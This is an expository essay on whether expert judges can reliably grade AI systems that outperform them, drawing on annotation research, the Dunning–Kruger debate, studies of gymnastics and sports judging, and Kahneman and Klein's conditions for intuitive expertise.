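# Expert judgement as ground truth for AI performance beyond the judges' own ability

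## What does it mean to use expert judgement as ground truth?

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers or grades that developers treat as correct when they score a system. For many tasks, these come from people with recognised skill in the field. Radiologists mark tumours on scans, lawyers grade contracts, and physicists write exam questions and their solutions. These people are the judges, and the person or AI system whose work they grade is the performer. For most of the history of AI, relying on judges caused little difficulty because they were plainly better at the task than the systems they judged. In a growing number of fields they no longer are, which makes it unclear what an expert's grade measures.

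The term "ground truth" is somewhat misleading. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines it as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and notes that this value need not match the one in the real world. In cancer diagnosis, the most reliable evidence comes from long follow-up, molecular tests and clinical outcomes, all of which are costly. According to *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*, ground truth is often a surrogate for such evidence, consisting of data that researchers assume to be correct, sometimes because a majority of several pathologists gave the same answer. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, by contrast, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reserve "ground truth" for the true value itself and call the expert answers that stand in for it "gold labels". The ISO/IEC usage suits the present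 question better because it allows for ground truth being wrong, which lets us ask how often it is.

### How experts score a system

In the simplest procedure, experts label a set of examples and developers compare the model's answers with those labels. Chip Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of fraud detection, where professional analysts label transactions as fraudulent or not. If the analysts label 1,000 card payments and the model gives the same answer on 960, it scores 96%. When the model flags a payment that the analysts labelled legitimate, this counts as an error, even if the payment was a fraud that the analysts missed.

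A written diagnosis or a legal memo can take many acceptable forms, so experts read the work and grade it, usually with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) draws on seven earlier studies of this kind, in which 11 physicians gave 9,217 scores to answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. One set of cases came with a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning.

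In a pairwise comparison the judge sees two pieces of work and picks the better one without grading either. Many people who could not put a number on a song, as Huyen remarks, can still tell which of two songs they like more. OpenAI used this method for GDPval, a test built from real tasks in 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by a human professional, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The best of the seven models they tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. (Models have improved a great deal since.)

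Earlier studies cited in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) found that comparisons are quicker and more intuitive than grades, and that judges agree more often when making them. Patwardhan and colleagues add that a win rate has no upper limit, since developers can always replace the human baseline with a stronger model. This removes the ceiling from the scale, but the judge must still be able to tell which of two very good pieces of work is better. A preference can also record what people believe rather than which answer is correct, as in Huyen's example of a user who asks whether mobile phone radiation causes brain tumours and then has to choose between a "yes" and a "no".

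A program can take the expert's place in any of these procedures. If the program is a large language model, it is called an LLM judge. Developers usually still check such a judge against experts. GDPval's automated grader, for example, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

### Self-consistency, agreement, accuracy and independent checks

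Writers on evaluation often conflate four things that differ in practice. Sleep scoring is a convenient example. Technicians look through a night's recording of brain activity for sleep spindles, which are short bursts of waves, and developers test detection software against the technicians' marks.

Self-consistency is how often one judge gives the same verdict when shown the same item again, and inter-rater agreement is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same item. *Automatic sleep spindle detection* cites Wendt and colleagues, who found that experts matched their own earlier scoring at 72% and each other's at 61%, on a scale where 100% means identical marks. When a judge's two readings conflict, at least one of them is wrong, so low self-consistency limits how good the judge can be. High self-consistency proves much less, because a technician with a fixed misconception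 about what a spindle looks like will repeat it every time.

Researchers seldom measure self-consistency. Harvey and colleagues cite a count showing that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, reported it. Showing judges the same items twice takes time and money, and Amidei proposes a cheaper test for pairwise comparisons. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has contradicted themselves within a single sitting. The test is weak if ties are not allowed, because only two of the eight possible patterns of answers to the three comparisons are circular. A judge who flips a coin each time would therefore pass in 75% of cases.

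Accuracy is how often a judgement matches the true answer, whether or not anyone can observe that answer. The term is often used more loosely. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, whose scheme Amidei summarises, distinguished stability (whether the same judge gives the same judgement again), reproducibility (whether different judges agree) and accuracy, which in this scheme is closeness to a given standard. If that standard is another expert's opinion, "accuracy" is just agreement with a more senior judge. *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)* explains that specialists who score videos of the bowel for signs of disease have no standard outside the human readers, so nobody can calculate the readers' accuracy and only methods based on consensus remain.

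An independent check establishes quality without relying on anyone's opinion. Examples include the result of a chess game and what later happens to a patient. Software allows many such checks. If a model writes a function to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a tester can run it on 15 and 20 and see whether it returns 5. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its language. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses Lean to test AI systems on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Nobody could have written an answer key for those problems, but Lean can check a proof without one. The test still requires some human judgement, because a person has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the conjecture mathematicians meant, but this is a far smaller job than judging the proof.

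### How judges can agree and all be wrong

Suppose three doctors trained at the same hospital, where they learned to dismiss a certain faint shadow on a chest X-ray as harmless when it is actually an early tumour. They each read the same ten X-rays, three of which show the shadow. Each doctor passes those three patients as healthy and reads the other seven X-rays correctly. A month later they read the same X-rays again and give the same answers.

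The doctors' self-consistency and agreement are both 100%, but their accuracy is 70%. A majority vote does not help, because they all give the same answers. If a developer scores two AI systems against those answers, a system that reads all ten X-rays correctly gets seven out of ten, and a system that has learned the doctors' mistake from its training data gets ten. The developer could rank the two systems correctly using the patients' later health, but not using the doctors' answers.

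A shared error is a mistake that several judges, or a judge and a performer, make on the same item. Harvey and colleagues note that judges can make shared errors by misunderstanding the concept in the same way, relying on the same flawed assumption, or reading an ambiguous instruction alike. Several of the people they interviewed from research teams said that high agreement between judges does not show that labels are correct, but most teams calculated agreement anyway, partly because reviewers expect to see it.

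Expert answers can be wrong on a large scale. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI models, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 202 of its physics questions. Of 98 questions on which the original grading had marked the model wrong, the audit attributed 86 to faults in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics questions in four tiers. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records corrections to 123 problems in the first three tiers and 12 in the fourth, and the removal of 12 more across all four. The physics figures probably omit some mistakes because they cover only answers that the original grading had rejected. They would miss any question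 on which the answer key and the model made the same error.

However, people could recognise these errors once they looked again. According to *Automatic sleep spindle detection*, a good part of the "false alarms" from spindle-detection software may be spindles that the experts overlooked, and the experts might recognise some of these on a second look. Errors that judges could not see however long they looked are a harder problem.

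### What "beyond the judges' own ability" means

A judge grades beyond their own ability when they could not have produced the work unaided. People use the phrase for several situations, some more worrying than others.

Sometimes the work is within the judge's ability, but the judge doesn't have enough time to do it. The tasks in GDPval take a professional about seven hours on average, and the graders, who belong to the same professions, spent a little over an hour on each comparison. A judge who is short of time may read the work superficially. Huyen points out that a judge may have to read a book to find out whether a fluent summary of it is correct. More hours or more judges would fix most of this problem.

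Sometimes a judge could not have done the work but can follow it. A mathematician may fail for years to find a proof, then read a colleague's in a week and confirm that each line follows from the lines before. The mathematician lacked the ability to discover the proof, but checking it plausibly does not require that ability.

And sometimes the judge cannot follow the work at all. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call the corresponding state of AI testing the "post-comprehension regime". They define it as the situation in which present methods no longer detect significant improvements in the best models, because at least one of four conditions holds:

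- people cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough;
- they cannot in practice verify a proposed reference answer;
- they cannot evaluate an answer as a whole;
- they cannot tell a difficult question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

A judge may be able to follow some parts of a piece of work but not others. Marro and colleagues observe that a judge may be unable to confirm that an entire 50-page proof is valid, but can often check one disputed step. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but failing to find one does not show that it is right. Judges may also be wrong about what they can follow, since someone who has misunderstood a proof can easily believe that they have understood it.

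### The grandmasters and the chess programs

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim uses an imagined case from chess to explain the problem. In 1970, a program called Mac Hack VI plays decently and has won some tournaments, but it is no match for a grandmaster. To measure progress, its developers ask grandmasters to grade the moves of each new program. For decades, the resulting rankings would have roughly matched the programs' real strength. By the late 1990s the method would have begun to fail, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. A decade later every chess engine was better than the best humans, and the grades would have been meaningless.

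Grading a program by how often it agrees with an expert works while the program is weaker than the expert, but fails once it is much stronger. Suppose a grandmaster marks a move as correct when it is the move they would have played. A weak program departs from the grandmaster's choices mostly by blundering, so fewer departures mean better chess. Once a program is much stronger than the grandmaster, it departs mostly where the grandmaster is mistaken, and it loses points for those better moves. Full marks go to a program that plays exactly like the grandmaster. Nobody can tell from the grades alone when the method stopped working.

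The example assumes that judges grade by their own preferred move. A grandmaster who has time to work out the point of a surprising move may well give it credit, and the chess studies discussed later bear on how far real players do this. Chess never depended on such grades, because developers have an independent check: they let the programs play each other and rank them by results. Manheim argues that without those games a grandmaster could not necessarily have told a program slightly better than humans from one vastly better.

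Medicine often lacks anything so convenient. Manheim imagines an AI system whose score goes down because it detects a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. The patient's illness a year later would show that the system was right, but only if someone goes back and compares. The problem is worse for treatment. If the system recommends a drug that doctors believe to be harmful, they will refuse to give it, so the outcome that could have proved them wrong never occurs.

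*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the general problem. Human raters say which of a model's outputs they prefer, whether text, code or actions, but the model has more expertise on the task than they do. For example, raters may be unable to tell from reading the model's code whether it will run. Developers then train the model on the raters' preferences, so the model learns any systematic errors in them. Rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it is known as scalable oversight, and AISI lists several possible aids for raters.

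AISI also assumes that each output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it at the time. It calls this quality the "ground truth", in the sense that Harvey and colleagues prefer. This assumption excludes matters of pure taste, which probably have no single right answer. For everything else, it means that whether the raters are mistaken is a factual question. Running the code or waiting to see what happens to the patient could settle it, even if no one has done so yet.

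## Must a judge be able to do the thing judged?

Some sports federations will not let people judge what they have never done well. *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015) reports that prospective German dressage judges had to have won medals of a certain level as riders, and that French judo had similar requirements. The German Gymnastics Federation, by contrast, licenses judges who could never perform some of the vaults they mark. These policies reflect different views of whether recognising good work takes the same skill as producing it. If it does, nobody can reliably grade a performer better than themselves, and experts' grades are of little use for an AI system that has overtaken them. If recognising good work is a separate and easier skill, experts may be able to keep grading such systems for some time.

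### Checking can be easier than producing

Finding the factors of 8051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions. A person who would have given up long before that can still confirm with certainty that 83 and 97 are correct by multiplying them, which takes a minute with pencil and paper.

Checking a factorisation is easy because it requires only the two factors, but other claims are harder to check. Suppose a planner proposes a round trip through 20 towns. A judge can confirm that the trip is shorter than 500 kilometres by adding up the distances. To confirm that no shorter trip exists, the judge has to rule out about 60 quadrillion alternatives, one by one or by a clever argument, which is roughly as hard as finding the shortest trip.

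Experts who grade work may have to judge whether it has a particular fault or whether it has any faults at all. Any spectator can see that a gymnast's knees are bent, even one who could not do a handstand with straight knees. But to say that a routine has no faults, a judge must know every way it could go wrong and have checked for all of them.

People are poor at estimating what they have failed to find. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment with Boggle, a game in which players search a grid of 16 letters for hidden words. Participants had three minutes for each of three grids. On average, they thought they had missed 18 words but had missed 154. Those who had missed more did not give higher estimates. After seeing the full list of words, participants lowered their opinion of their own ability. They could evidently recognise words they had been unable to find,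 so checking was again easier than producing.

The same thing happens with faults. In another study that Dunning cites, first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then reviewed a video of their work with an instructor. The students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. Students caught 92% of the glove errors that the instructors saw, but only 24% of the errors with cleaning solutions and 15% of those with swabs. This looks more like ignorance of particular rules than general carelessness. A student who doesn't know how to handle a swab won't notice the mistake on video either.

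Trained judges also miss many errors, at least when there is much to watch. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study in which 30 rhythmic gymnastics judges watched videos of five gymnasts performing together. International judges reported about 40% of the errors, and national and novice judges about 20%.

A judge who catches 40% of faults can still rank performers. If one routine has 20 faults and another has five, the judge will notice about eight in the first and two in the second, and rank them correctly. This works as long as the judge is about equally likely to notice a fault in either routine. It fails when the best two performers differ only in faults the judge can't see, because both performances then look clean. The ability to spot faults therefore lets a judge assess performers somewhat better than themselves, but the faults that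 separate very strong performers may be the ones the judge never learned to see.

### Knowing a field without practising it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have the best-known account of how someone can understand a field without working in it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) they distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in its language and standards. People acquire interactional expertise by talking at length with those who have contributory expertise. Collins and Evans think that the management of large scientific projects and a good deal of peer review depend on interactional expertise.

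Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and he tested the idea on himself. A physicist set seven questions about the field, and both Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to identify the real physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

This is good evidence that a person can learn to talk about a field as its practitioners do without learning to practise it. This helps a judge, who mostly needs to know the field's standards, because practitioners can explain many of those in words. A theatre critic who can't act may have learned enough from actors and directors to tell a good Hamlet from a bad one, even when the performance is better than any the critic could give.

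Interactional experts learn everything they know about a field from its practitioners, so they will also pick up the practitioners' mistakes. In the earlier example of the three doctors who dismissed a faint shadow on X-rays, a sociologist who had spent years at their hospital would have learned to dismiss it too. Collins's test measured whether he could pass as a physicist, so it would not have shown whether he could tell a very good physicist from a great one. Collins and Evans themselves regard "downward discrimination", in which a person judges someone who knows less, as much more reliable than judging upwards.

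### The argument that judging and doing are one skill

Justin Kruger and David Dunning made the opposing case in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). On their view, answering well and recognising a good answer take the same skill. For example, a judge needs the rules of grammar to tell whether a sentence is grammatical, and a writer needs the same rules to write a grammatical sentence. Someone who does not know a rule will break it, and will also fail to notice when they or anyone else has broken it. Dunning calls this a double burden, and thinks it applies in many areas of life, including logical argument.

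Earlier research gave the idea some support. Dunning lists studies in which stronger performers were better than weaker ones at telling which of their own answers or moves were right. The participants included students sitting exams, clinicians making psychiatric diagnoses and bridge players. Two other studies found no such difference.

Kruger and Dunning's most relevant experiment used a 20-question grammar test. Students at Cornell University took the test and estimated how they had done compared with their peers. Some weeks later, the researchers invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter. Each student graded five other participants' tests, chosen to reflect the whole range of scores, then looked at their own test again and gave a new estimate.

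The bottom group had scored at the 10th percentile on average but had originally placed themselves at the 61st. After grading their peers' tests, they placed themselves at the 65th, which was not a statistically significant change. The top group had scored at the 89th percentile and raised their estimate from the 70th to the 80th, because they saw that others had done worse than they had assumed. The bottom group had the same kind of evidence but did not correct their estimate.

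The grades the students gave to other people are more informative about who can judge whom than their views of themselves, which get most of the commentary. The top group's grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ordering and spacing. The bottom group's had a correlation of 0.37. Weak students were therefore worse judges, as Kruger and Dunning predicted. But 0.37 is well above zero, so students who had done worse than nine in ten of their peers still tended to give better tests higher grades. The groups were small, and because the tests ranged from poor to excellent, some of the distinctions must have been easy. The experiment does not show whether a weak student could have told the best test from the second best.

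Dunning later took up that problem with Jeremy Cone, in work on what they named the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. Their participants were better at recognising peers who had done badly than peers who had done very well. The double burden offers the same explanation here as for the grandmasters who grade chess programs. A judge who disagrees with a much weaker performer is usually right, but one who disagrees with a much stronger performer is usually wrong. If this holds for experts, they could remain good at identifying bad AI systems long after they can no longer identify the best one.

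Expert judges may not notice when work is beyond their ability to assess. Dunning suggests that people admit ignorance when they have nothing to build an answer from. Hardly anyone would offer to perform a triple heart bypass on a friend, but football fans have heard enough talk about tactics to believe they could manage the team. Experts are more like the fans, since they always have plenty of relevant knowledge to form an opinion from. An oncologist who reads a treatment plan beyond their understanding will probably still have a view about it.

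### What the statistical criticism affects

Statisticians and psychologists have argued for over two decades about the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that weak performers greatly overestimate themselves. In a typical study, reported by Dunning, 141 students estimated how they had done in an exam. Those in the bottom quarter were at the 12th percentile on average but thought they were near the 60th. Critics argue that such a result can appear even if weak performers have no special difficulty in judging themselves.

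Suppose that students in a class have no idea how they did, and all guess the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, overestimate themselves by about 53 points, while the top quarter, at about the 88th, underestimate themselves by about 23. A graph of these numbers has the familiar shape of the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though weak and strong students know equally little about how they did. Real students have a vague idea. When guesses are only loosely related to scores, people with extreme scores make less extreme guesses on average, which is called regression to the mean. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that the pattern is explained by regression combined with most people's tendency to rate themselves above average.

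Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman (2006) found that on difficult tasks, where almost everyone felt they had done badly, the poorest performers estimated their rank fairly well and the best performers misjudged theirs. If lack of skill were the main cause of the errors, making the task harder should not have shifted them from the poorest performers to the best. Defenders of the effect have replied with better methods. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) tested thousands of people on grammar and logic and compared several mathematical models of how they estimated their scores. In the best-fitting models, weaker performers were also less able to tell whether a given answer was correct.

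The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect is about self-assessment. The critics' argument depends on using each person's test score twice, to sort people into groups and as the truth against which to compare their guesses. The study of students grading other people's tests did not use scores this way. The researchers compared each student's grades with the scores of five strangers, and regression to the mean does not explain why the weaker students' grades matched those scores less well. The critics have therefore not shown that weak performers judge others well, but the evidence that they judge others badly is much more limited than the evidence on self-assessment.

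### Gymnastics judges who can and cannot do the skill

Kruger and Dunning made an exception for physical skills. They noted that many people, such as coaches, understand basketball very well but cannot dunk. The ability to judge should be especially separate from the ability to perform in gymnastics, because a published code describes how each movement should look. A judge compares what they see with that description, which takes no strength or balance. If being able to perform a skill helped judges even here, it would suggest the link between doing and judging is quite general.

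In a 2012 experiment, gymnastics judges who could perform a balance beam skill themselves judged it significantly more accurately than judges who could not, as Pizzera reports in the later review. Pizzera showed 58 regional judges videos of 31 gymnasts performing the skill, and measured accuracy by how close each judge came to the correct score. Pizzera set that score by combining detailed video analysis with the ratings of expert judges who could use replays and slow motion. Whether a judge could do the skill explained 26% of the variation in the scores of judging quality, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Adding the judges' general experience as gymnasts, spectators or judges did not improve the prediction.

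That effect is large, but the study did not randomly assign judges to learn the skill, so those who could perform it may have differed in other ways, such as age. Raab and Araújo (2019) note in *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* that the study relied on a questionnaire to identify who could perform the skill. Pizzera explained the effect by proposing that judges draw on the memory of their own movements as an additional source of information. Raab and Araújo offer a simpler explanation, that practising a skill teaches people which parts of the movement to watch. The difference matters in practice because a coach could probably teach someone where to look without teaching them to perform the skill.

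A second experiment, which Pizzera and two colleagues published in 2018, did not replicate the result. They had 35 judges mark 21 gymnasts on the vault while a device tracked the judges' eyes. The 15 judges with a higher licence were more accurate than the 20 with a lower one, but judges who could do the vault were no more accurate than those who could not. According to Ziv and colleagues, the judges who could do the vault had longer fixations and paid more attention to the legs. Some of their viewing habits resembled those of the judges with a higher licence. With 35 judges, the experiment would probably have detected an advantage as large as the one on the beam, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The two experiments suggest that being able to do a skill sometimes helps a judge but is not a requirement.

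Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas (2012), in *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, compared experience of judging a skill with experience of performing it. Their 23 licensed judges had about eight years of judging experience, and none had ever been able to do a handspring on the vault. Their 23 "laypeople" were sports students who could do the handspring but had never judged and did not know the judging guidelines. Both groups watched 20 handsprings at normal speed and scored each from zero to eight. The laypeople's scores were about one point lower on average, but the two groups ranked the gymnasts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.87.

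The groups seem to have reached that order in different ways. Heinen and colleagues measured the gymnasts' movements from the videos. Nine specific measurements, such as speed at take-off and the angle at which the body met the vaulting table, accounted for 68% of the variation in the judges' scores, after a correction for the number of measurements, but only 41% of the variation in the laypeople's scores. The laypeople's scores were more closely related to how far the whole movement resembled a model handspring. These differences are uncertain because there were only 20 vaults, but they fit the idea that judges learn to check specific features, while gymnasts learn the overall shape of a movement.

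This study had no correct score, so it can't quite show that both kinds of experience make people accurate, though it is sometimes cited as showing that. The data don't settle whether the judges were a point too generous or the laypeople a point too harsh. The experiment also didn't include people who could neither judge nor do a handspring, and they might have produced much the same ranking if the differences between the vaults were plain enough. *The Relationship Between the Perceived Movement Quality and the Kinematic Pattern* (Mack, Schmidt and Heinen, 2021) did include complete novices, in a test based on pairwise comparisons of 11 performances on the beam. The pattern of the judges' and coaches' preferences was about as similar to the novices' pattern (0.68, where 1 means identical) as to the athletes' (0.62).

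### Tests against a measured answer

In most of these studies the correct score was itself the opinion of other judges, who could often watch in slow motion. Veit, in *How Does Auditory Information Influence Observers' Perception*, used a question with a measurable answer. Participants saw pairs of somersaults, drawn as stick figures, and said which gymnast had stayed in the air longer. The flights lasted roughly 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, and the video recordings gave the exact times. The 12 current gymnasts did best, followed by the 12 judges and coaches, and then the 12 laypeople.

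The task included the sound of the gymnast's feet on the floor, sometimes altered to mislead, which may have favoured people used to hearing themselves take off. In an earlier study, which Veit summarises, judges and coaches did better than gymnasts without sound. Timing a somersault is also a small part of judging one. Still, an independent check here confirms that people who can do a movement perceive some things about it that experienced observers miss.

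Other experiments show that practising an action can improve people's ability to perceive it, a causal link that comparisons between existing groups cannot establish. Raab and Araújo describe one in which blindfolded volunteers learned to walk while swinging their arms in an unnatural rhythm. Afterwards they were better at recognising that rhythm in moving dots on a screen, although they had never seen themselves do it. Those who had learned the movement best also recognised it best. The effect is less clear in a realistic judging task. Pizzera reports a study in which footballers practised faking being fouled for six weeks. They were no better at judging ambiguous fouls immediately afterwards, but showed an advantage in a later test.

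Being able to do something is not enough to judge it well either. Ziv and colleagues also review a study in which rugby referees and experienced players judged videos of scrums. Elite and trainee referees were right in 53 to 58% of cases and the players in 39%. The players knew scrums from experience, but had never had to decide which of the four possible rulings applied. In pole vaulting, by contrast, athletes were about as accurate as judges at spotting illegal contact with the bar, and spectators were less accurate than both. Pizzera and Raab compared 370 officials from four sports and found that the value of having played, watched or officiated differed from sport to sport. In trampolining, officiating experience best predicted how well judges performed, but years as an athlete also helped. Their measure of performance relied on written exams and supervisors' evaluations, so it may partly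 reflect what supervisors expect of a good official.

One small study holds athletic ability constant and varies judging experience instead. *Exploring the influence of judging experience on individual differences* had three novice figure skating judges and three skaters mark 30 double Axel jumps. All six had passed the same skating test. Compared with the official scores from the 2019 World Championships, the judges were off by 1.06 points on average and the skaters by 0.91, on a scale from −5 to +5. The difference was not significant, and six people are far too few to show that judging experience makes no difference. Still, the result fits with the others in suggesting that a first judging qualification adds little for someone who can already do the jump. The next section covers what judges gain from many more years of practice and feedback.

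### How judging error changes with the quality of the routine

All these studies compare one judge with another. For judging beyond one's ability, it also matters whether the same judge becomes more or less accurate as the performer improves. In *Judging the judges*, Mercier and Heiniger (2021) built a statistical system for monitoring international gymnastics judges that accounts for this. They treat each mark as the routine's true level plus a random error, whose typical size depends on the apparatus and the routine's quality. The system then divides a judge's actual error by the typical error for that kind of routine. A mark that is 0.2 points off counts as 2 where judges are typically off by 0.1, but as 0.5 where they are typically off by 0.4. Without this adjustment, a judge who happened to mark routines that are harder to judge would look worse than an equally good colleague.

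Mercier and Heiniger found that judges' marks in gymnastics and several other sports are closest together for the best athletes, although one might expect judging to become harder as performers improve. The likely reason is that gymnastics judges deduct points for faults and must decide how serious each one is. An excellent routine has fewer faults to disagree about than a mediocre one.

The pattern is reassuring about elite gymnastics, because most judges on a panel would give similar marks to the routines that decide medals. It is less reassuring about whether judges can grade performers who have surpassed them. Nobody has an independent record of a routine's true level, so Mercier and Heiniger have to estimate it from judges' marks. An error that all the judges share, such as overlooking the same small fault, therefore does not appear in the data. As gymnasts improve, faults that every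 judge overlooks are likely to make up a larger share of the faults that remain.

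## When does experience make an expert's judgement accurate?

Long practice makes people accurate in some occupations, but in others it mainly makes them confident. An international gymnastics judge who has marked thousands of routines is therefore not necessarily accurate. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out what separates the two kinds of occupation. Kahneman was known for experiments in which professional intuition went wrong, and Klein for field studies of people whose intuition worked remarkably well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

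### Regular cues and clear feedback

Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind, and that knowledge supplies the answer. On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as a child who recognizes a dog.

Intuition can be skilled only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things a person can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

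Experts who meet both conditions may still be unable to name the cues they use. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers identified the signs by going through particular cases with the nurses. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Fire commanders also work largely by recognition. They usually think of a single course of action, imagine carrying it out, and look for another only if they foresee a problem they can't easily fix. By one estimate, chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces.

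Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price, so traders have little to learn however long they practise. Long-range political forecasting seems to fail it too. Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasters for about 15 years and found them no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting distant political events.

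Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician often sensed that patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and felt their tongues to check. The patients did fall ill, because the physician's unwashed hands spread the disease from one to the next. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked". Uncertainty alone does not prevent learning. People can learn poker because better bets win more often in the long run, even though good players lose many hands.

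Some of the evidence for skilled intuition is weaker than the chess example suggests, because few fields have a measure of skill like chess ratings. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by asking their colleagues. A fire captain counts as an expert if other firefighters think a fire would have spread less under that captain's command. Colleagues' opinions can separate very good commanders from mediocre ones, but they can't show how far the best commander falls short of what is possible.

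### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt certain about each new candidate, and later named this certainty the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. Three weak reports based on the same rumour can produce a very confident judgement. People also have no internal signal that distinguishes an intuition based on practice from a guess. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people who say they are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

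Being able to check an answer more easily than produce it helps judges only if they actually check, and people often fail to do so even when checking is easy. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs five cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, though all of them could have done the sum.

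People in some professions, such as weather forecasting and engineering, know the limits of their competence better than others and tend to refuse questions outside it. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Experts who grade AI systems seldom have all three. For example, a lawyer who grades model-written contracts will probably never learn whether any of them held up in court.

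### Which occupations show skilled judgement

The psychologist James Shanteau had reached a similar view from a survey of occupations. In the early 1990s, some researchers thought experts had many biases, and others thought them better than novices in almost every way. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that both groups were partly right because they had studied different kinds of experts. The sceptics had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while the admirers had studied those who work on more static problems, such as physicists.

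In Shanteau's lists, which Kahneman and Klein reproduce, livestock judges, soil judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts showed real expertise. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Skill was more likely where outcomes were predictable, the subject matter was stable, and experts had plenty of experience and good feedback. Grain inspectors have all these advantages, but admissions officers lack good feedback because they never learn how rejected applicants would have done.

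Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at assessing unpaid invoices but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm among professionals. It also contributes to overconfidence, because a financial analyst who can tell whether a company will do well may assume they can also tell whether its shares are cheap.

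The accuracy of an expert's judgement can depend more on the task than on the expert. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) examined weather forecasters' predictions of temperature and of rain or snow, which were highly accurate. Differences between the two tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters, and forecasts were more accurate for the more predictable task. It is therefore more useful to ask what weather forecasters are predicting than whether they are good judges, as they do less well with hail, for example.

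Companies that evaluate AI now cite this research in support of expert graders. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how the firm Forum AI turns experts' reasoning into standards for LLM judges. They argue that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. This may be true of particular tasks, but Shanteau lists intelligence analysts and court judges as poor performers, so the claim needs evidence for each task. Forum AI first used the method to grade AI answers about the news for their sources and neutrality. The experts agreed with one another fairly well, but it is hard to see what event could have shown one of them that an answer they considered neutral was biased.

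### Formulas that predict better than experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as success at college and whether offenders would offend again. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also cite a later review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63 of them, experts did better in eight, and neither had an advantage in the other 65.

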